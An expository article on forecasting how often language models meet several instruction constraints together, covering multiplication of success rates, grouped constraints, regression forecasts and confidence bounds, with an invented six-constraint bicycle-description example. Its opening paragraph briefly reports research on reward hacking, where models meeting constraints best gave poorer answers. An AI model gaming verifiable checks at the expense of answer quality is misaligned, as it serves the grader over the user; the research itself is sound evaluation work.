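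A response can also meet every constraint and answer the request badly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models with higher constraint scores tended to give poorer answers. All the models it compares answered well without constraints, but when constraints were added, quality fell most in the models that followed them best. Ferraz and colleagues saw a milder effect in their IFEval test. For responses that Mistral revised under the programs' guidance, a separate model judge preferred the original 31% of the time and the revision 20%.

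## How should joint success be predicted for an untested combination?

The best forecast multiplies the constraints' individual success rates, measured on prompts with as many constraints as the untested combination. Constraints that depend on the same output feature count as one, and responses that fail as a whole are handled separately. This predicts the average success rate over many prompts, but bounding the failure rate of a particular prompt requires testing that prompt.

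### Four rules and one prompt

Each pattern of failure calls for a different rule:

| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Near independence | Multiply the in-company rates. |
| Shared output feature | Treat the constraints that depend on it as one group, and multiply across groups. |
| Common cause | Estimate how often it occurs, then multiply the chance that it is absent by the success rates in its absence. |
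| Interference | Measure every rate at the intended k. |

Take a prompt with six constraints:

> Describe a folding bicycle for an online shop in exactly five sentences. Their first letters must spell DREAM. Use at most 60 words. Include the keyword "commute". Do not use any digits. Do not use the word "easy".

Suppose a tester has never combined these six constraints but has tried each one alone and in many other six-constraint prompts. In 10% of the responses to the six-constraint prompts, the model used its whole output limit on reasoning and returned no description, so the tester counted every constraint as failed. The 10% and the success rates below are invented.

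| Constraint | Alone | Six constraints, all responses | Six constraints, responses with a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five sentences | 98% | 81.0% | 90% |
| First letters spell DREAM | 95% | 72.0% | 80% |
| At most 60 words | 99% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Includes "commute" | 99% | 88.2% | 98% |
| No digits | 99% | 89.1% | 99% |
| Avoids "easy" | 98% | 85.5% | 95% |

Whenever the first letters spelled DREAM, the response also had five sentences, so the model met both constraints in 80% of the descriptions. The other failures were independent. If the new prompt follows the same pattern, the model will meet all six constraints in 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 63%, of its responses. The rules give these predictions:

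| Method | Predicted joint success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the rates measured alone | 89% |
| Multiply the in-company rates | 34% |
| Group the two sentence constraints, then multiply | 41% |
| Separate out the missing descriptions, then multiply | 57% |
| Separate out the missing descriptions and group | 63% |

The rates measured alone don't include the interference. The rates measured alongside other constraints do, but multiplying them treats the missing descriptions as six separate risks, which by itself cuts the prediction to 0.9⁶, or 53%. Multiplying also penalises a wrong sentence count twice. Only the last method accounts for all the patterns in this example.

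A tester can often find the groups before collecting any data by checking which verifiers depend on the same property. Constraints that compete, such as a word limit and a long list of required details, also belong in one group. But the tester usually has to measure a group's success rate, because the separate rates don't determine it. In Vasileva's tests, the rates for an exact sentence count and an acrostic were 54% and 50%, so the joint rate would be 27% if they were independent. With the phi of 0.50 that she found for this pair, the model would meet both about 39% of the time. This figure is rough because the rates are averages over models and values of k.

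The rate of a common cause of failure, such as refusal, should be estimated from prompts similar to the new one. If a model refuses the same prompts each time, as GPT-5.2 probably does, its chance of refusing a new prompt may be close to zero or close to one.

Testing with the intended number of constraints can change which model looks better. In Vasileva's tests with one constraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 91% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 79%. With eight constraints, Gemini met 30% of the individual constraints and Claude met 66%. Claude's higher output limit may explain part of the reversal, so the tester should also use the intended output limit.

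### Forecasts from regression

Measuring every constraint at every k takes many responses. Harada and colleagues (2025) tested cheaper forecasts on six models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. The simplest is a logistic regression that uses only the number of constraints:

log-odds of meeting all k constraints = a + b × k

The regression estimates a and b from past responses. With a negative b, each added constraint multiplies the odds of complete success by the same factor below 1. A second version adds a term for each type of constraint, so that it can tell easy types from hard ones. The beta-binomial fit described earlier uses neither the type nor a separate effect of k. These are the average errors in percentage points, ignoring their direction:

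| Forecast | ManyIFEval, k = 5 | ManyIFEval, k = 10 | StyleMBPP, k = 3 | StyleMBPP, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, number of constraints | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic, number and types | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Beta-binomial | 5 | 6 | 5 | 19 |

On the writing tasks in ManyIFEval, the simplest regression predicted joint success as well as multiplying each instruction's success rate when other instructions were present. The beta-binomial forecast failed on StyleMBPP's six coding rules, probably because the line-length rule became much harder for some models as more rules were added. The forecast assumes the same distribution of success chances for any number of rules, so it cannot represent that change.

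Harada and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Prediction errors stopped shrinking much beyond about 500 responses for ManyIFEval and 300 for StyleMBPP, which is 50 tasks at each number of constraints in both cases. They tested this only on GPT-4o, so a model with more erratic failures might need more data.

The paper describes these forecasts as working for unseen combinations, but its design guarantees no overlap between training and test combinations only at k = 5 on ManyIFEval and k = 3 on StyleMBPP. At k = 6 on StyleMBPP, every prompt sets the same six rules, so the error there measures only how well a forecast carries over to new programming problems.

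### Extrapolating to longer lists

Forecasts are much less reliable for lists longer than any in the training data. Harada and colleagues trained the simplest regression on shorter lists and used it to predict the joint success rate at ten constraints:

| Training data | Average error at k = 10 | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 constraints | 15 points | 16 points |
| Up to 7 constraints | 9 points | 9 points |
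| Up to 9 constraints | 3 points | 4 points |

The large standard deviation in the first row means that the error varied greatly. One reason can be seen in the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose joint success rate fell from 95% at k = 1 to 72% at k = 5. A logistic curve fitted to its published rates for one to five constraints predicts 19% at k = 10, but the observed rate was 48%. The curve multiplies the odds of success by about 0.62 for each added constraint, so the predicted rate falls by a larger percentage each time. Claude's actual rate fell by about 7% of its previous value per constraint throughout.

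Another way to extrapolate is to multiply success rates. If failures are independent and constraints remain equally hard, the rate at ten constraints should be the square of the rate at five. Claude's rate at five is 72%, so squaring predicts 52% at ten. Squaring overestimates the rate for all of the same six models, by about 8 points on average, as one would expect if interference continues to grow after k = 5. This comparison favours squaring because it uses all the data instead of the training half.

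A smooth curve cannot predict when a model will suddenly stop following a rule. When the number of rules on StyleMBPP rose from five to six, Gemini 1.5 Pro's joint success rate fell from 45% to 13%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 68%. The regression trained on up to three rules had an average error of 14 points at six rules, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the observed rates.

A similar problem arises when a model has to process many inputs. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 2,000 short items to classify and count, or numbers to add up. Every model had handled each item correctly on its own. Performance declined only slightly at about 20 to 100 items, but success rates fell below 20% at 2,000.

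Such a collapse can happen without a sudden change in the model. If the model handled each item correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of 100 items right 90% of the time, but all of 2,000 only 14% of the time. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy per item could easily go unnoticed in a test with 100 items, but with 2,000 items the higher rate would raise the chance of getting them all right from 14% to 82%.

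### Which errors are safe?

For a user who needs every constraint met, underestimating joint success is usually safer than overestimating it. In the bicycle example, the product of in-company rates predicts 34%, while the model achieves 63%. A shop relying on this forecast might reject a usable model or split the prompt unnecessarily, but it would not get more failures than it expected. The product of isolated rates predicts 89%, so the shop would expect to discard 11% of the descriptions but would have to discard 37%.

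Multiplying the success rates of the individual constraints, each measured with the others present, underestimates joint success when the successes tend to occur together (positive orthant dependence). The product can exceed the true joint rate if the constraints trade off against each other or if the measured rates are noisy.

Multiplying the success rates for each constraint alone often overstates joint success, but sometimes understates it. The 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested met three format constraints together in 12.5% of tasks, whereas cubing their average rate for single constraints gives 3.7%. Pooling the models and keeping only solvable tasks may explain part of the gap, but correlation between failures probably raised the joint rate too.

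*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and spoken or written commands, separates two reasons why joint success can be lower than the product of the individual success rates. Its illustration has six test cases and six kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera or different lighting. Multiplying the success rates for each disturbance gives 58%. The robot passes all six separate tests in three cases (50%), but succeeds in only two (33%) when all the disturbances occur together. The drop from 58% to 50% comes from how the failures are spread over the cases, and the drop from 50% to 33% comes from combining the disturbances. Comparing only the 58% and the 33% would not separate these effects.

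If only one of several attempts needs to succeed, as with retries or a backup agent, a forecast that assumes independence overestimates the chance of success when failures are positively correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ran 18,000 missions with pairs of AI agents. When the pair were two instances of the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time.

Some forecasts need no assumption about independence. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), which concerns the recall of several associations from one prompt, derives a sufficient condition from the lower Fréchet bound. The chance of failing at least one constraint stays within a given limit if the individual failure rates add up to no more than that limit. To fail at most 5% of the time on six constraints, a model could fail each one 0.8% of the time. These rates must be measured with other constraints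 in the prompt.

This condition quickly becomes useless as success rates fall. The in-company failure rates in the bicycle example add up to 98.7%, so we can be sure only that the model meets all six constraints at least 1.3% of the time. Using the known structure helps here too. In responses with a description, the failure rates for the sentence group and the other four constraints are 20%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 5%, which add up to 33%. The model must then meet every constraint in at least 67% of descriptions, or 60% of all responses, even if the remaining failures are not independent. That minimum is close to the true 63%. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how components fail together, then finding the lowest joint rate consistent with those measurements.

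### Why an average forecast is not a guarantee

A small average error can hide large errors for particular combinations. GPT-4o met all the constraints in 57% of ManyIFEval's five-constraint prompts. A regression that uses only the number of constraints gives every such prompt the same forecast, but the separate success rates that Harada and colleagues list for GPT-4o suggest very different results for two sets of five:

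| Five constraints | Product of GPT-4o's isolated rates |
|---|---|
| Title, quotation marks, no commas, required keywords, lowercase | 95% |
| Specific character count, sentence count, uppercase word count, bullet points, placeholders | 33% |

Interference would probably lower both figures, but the gap between them is too large to ignore. Adding constraint types to the regression reduced its average error by only about a point because the evaluation compared rates averaged over many prompts, where errors on easy and hard combinations can cancel. The improvement for a particular combination could be much larger.

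Averages over models have the same weakness. Vasileva's curve closely predicted the average of her 15 models, but when she fitted a curve to each model separately, ten of the curves were too low at k = 12.

A new kind of prompt can change success rates even if the constraints are familiar. Xu and colleagues took their format constraints from IFBench, an earlier benchmark, and placed them in conversations of four to ten user turns. Seven open models scored about half as well as on IFBench, although their ranking stayed much the same. The new tasks can also contain more constraints, so the conversation format may not explain the whole drop. A forecast fitted to IFBench would probably have identified the better models but greatly overstated their scores.

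A forecast of joint success applies only to the model settings and verifier used to produce its data, because changing either can change the joint success rate. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's joint success rate on the format constraints from 22% to 38%. On requirements of meaning and style, replacing one judge model with another changed a model's joint rate by about 7 points on average when both judged the same responses.

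### Testing the combination directly

A direct test avoids the problem of correlation between constraints, because it counts each response as a single success or failure. If the true joint failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Sixty successes in a row put it below 5%, and 300 put it below 1%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

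If the target is a failure rate below 1%, a single failure doesn't mean that a model misses it. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of producing 300 successes in a row, so the tester should plan a larger test that allows for a few failures.

Testing one combination takes 300 responses, about as many as a regression that covers every list length. Regression is therefore more useful for comparing many possible prompts, while a direct test is more useful for checking the prompt that will be used.

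The bound is weaker when trials are not independent. Suppose a shop tests this set of constraints on 60 different bicycles, with five attempts at each, and sees no failures. If the 300 attempts were independent, the bound would be 1%. But if a model always or never fails on a given bicycle, repeat attempts add no information, and the bound is 5%. Counting each bicycle as one trial gives a valid bound however correlated the attempts are, provided the shop chose the bicycles independently.

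For correlations between these extremes, a *design effect* gives an approximate correction. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average, and for m attempts per prompt with correlation r between them it equals

1 + (m − 1) × r

Vasileva's results for five attempts at the same prompt fit a correlation of about 0.55, which gives a design effect of 3.2. The 300 responses therefore carry about as much information as 94 independent ones, so the bound is about 3%.

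The shop must also choose the test bicycles at random from those it plans to describe. If it tests only bicycles with short, simple names, the shop will learn little about bicycles with a digit in their name, for which the ban on digits would be much harder to follow.
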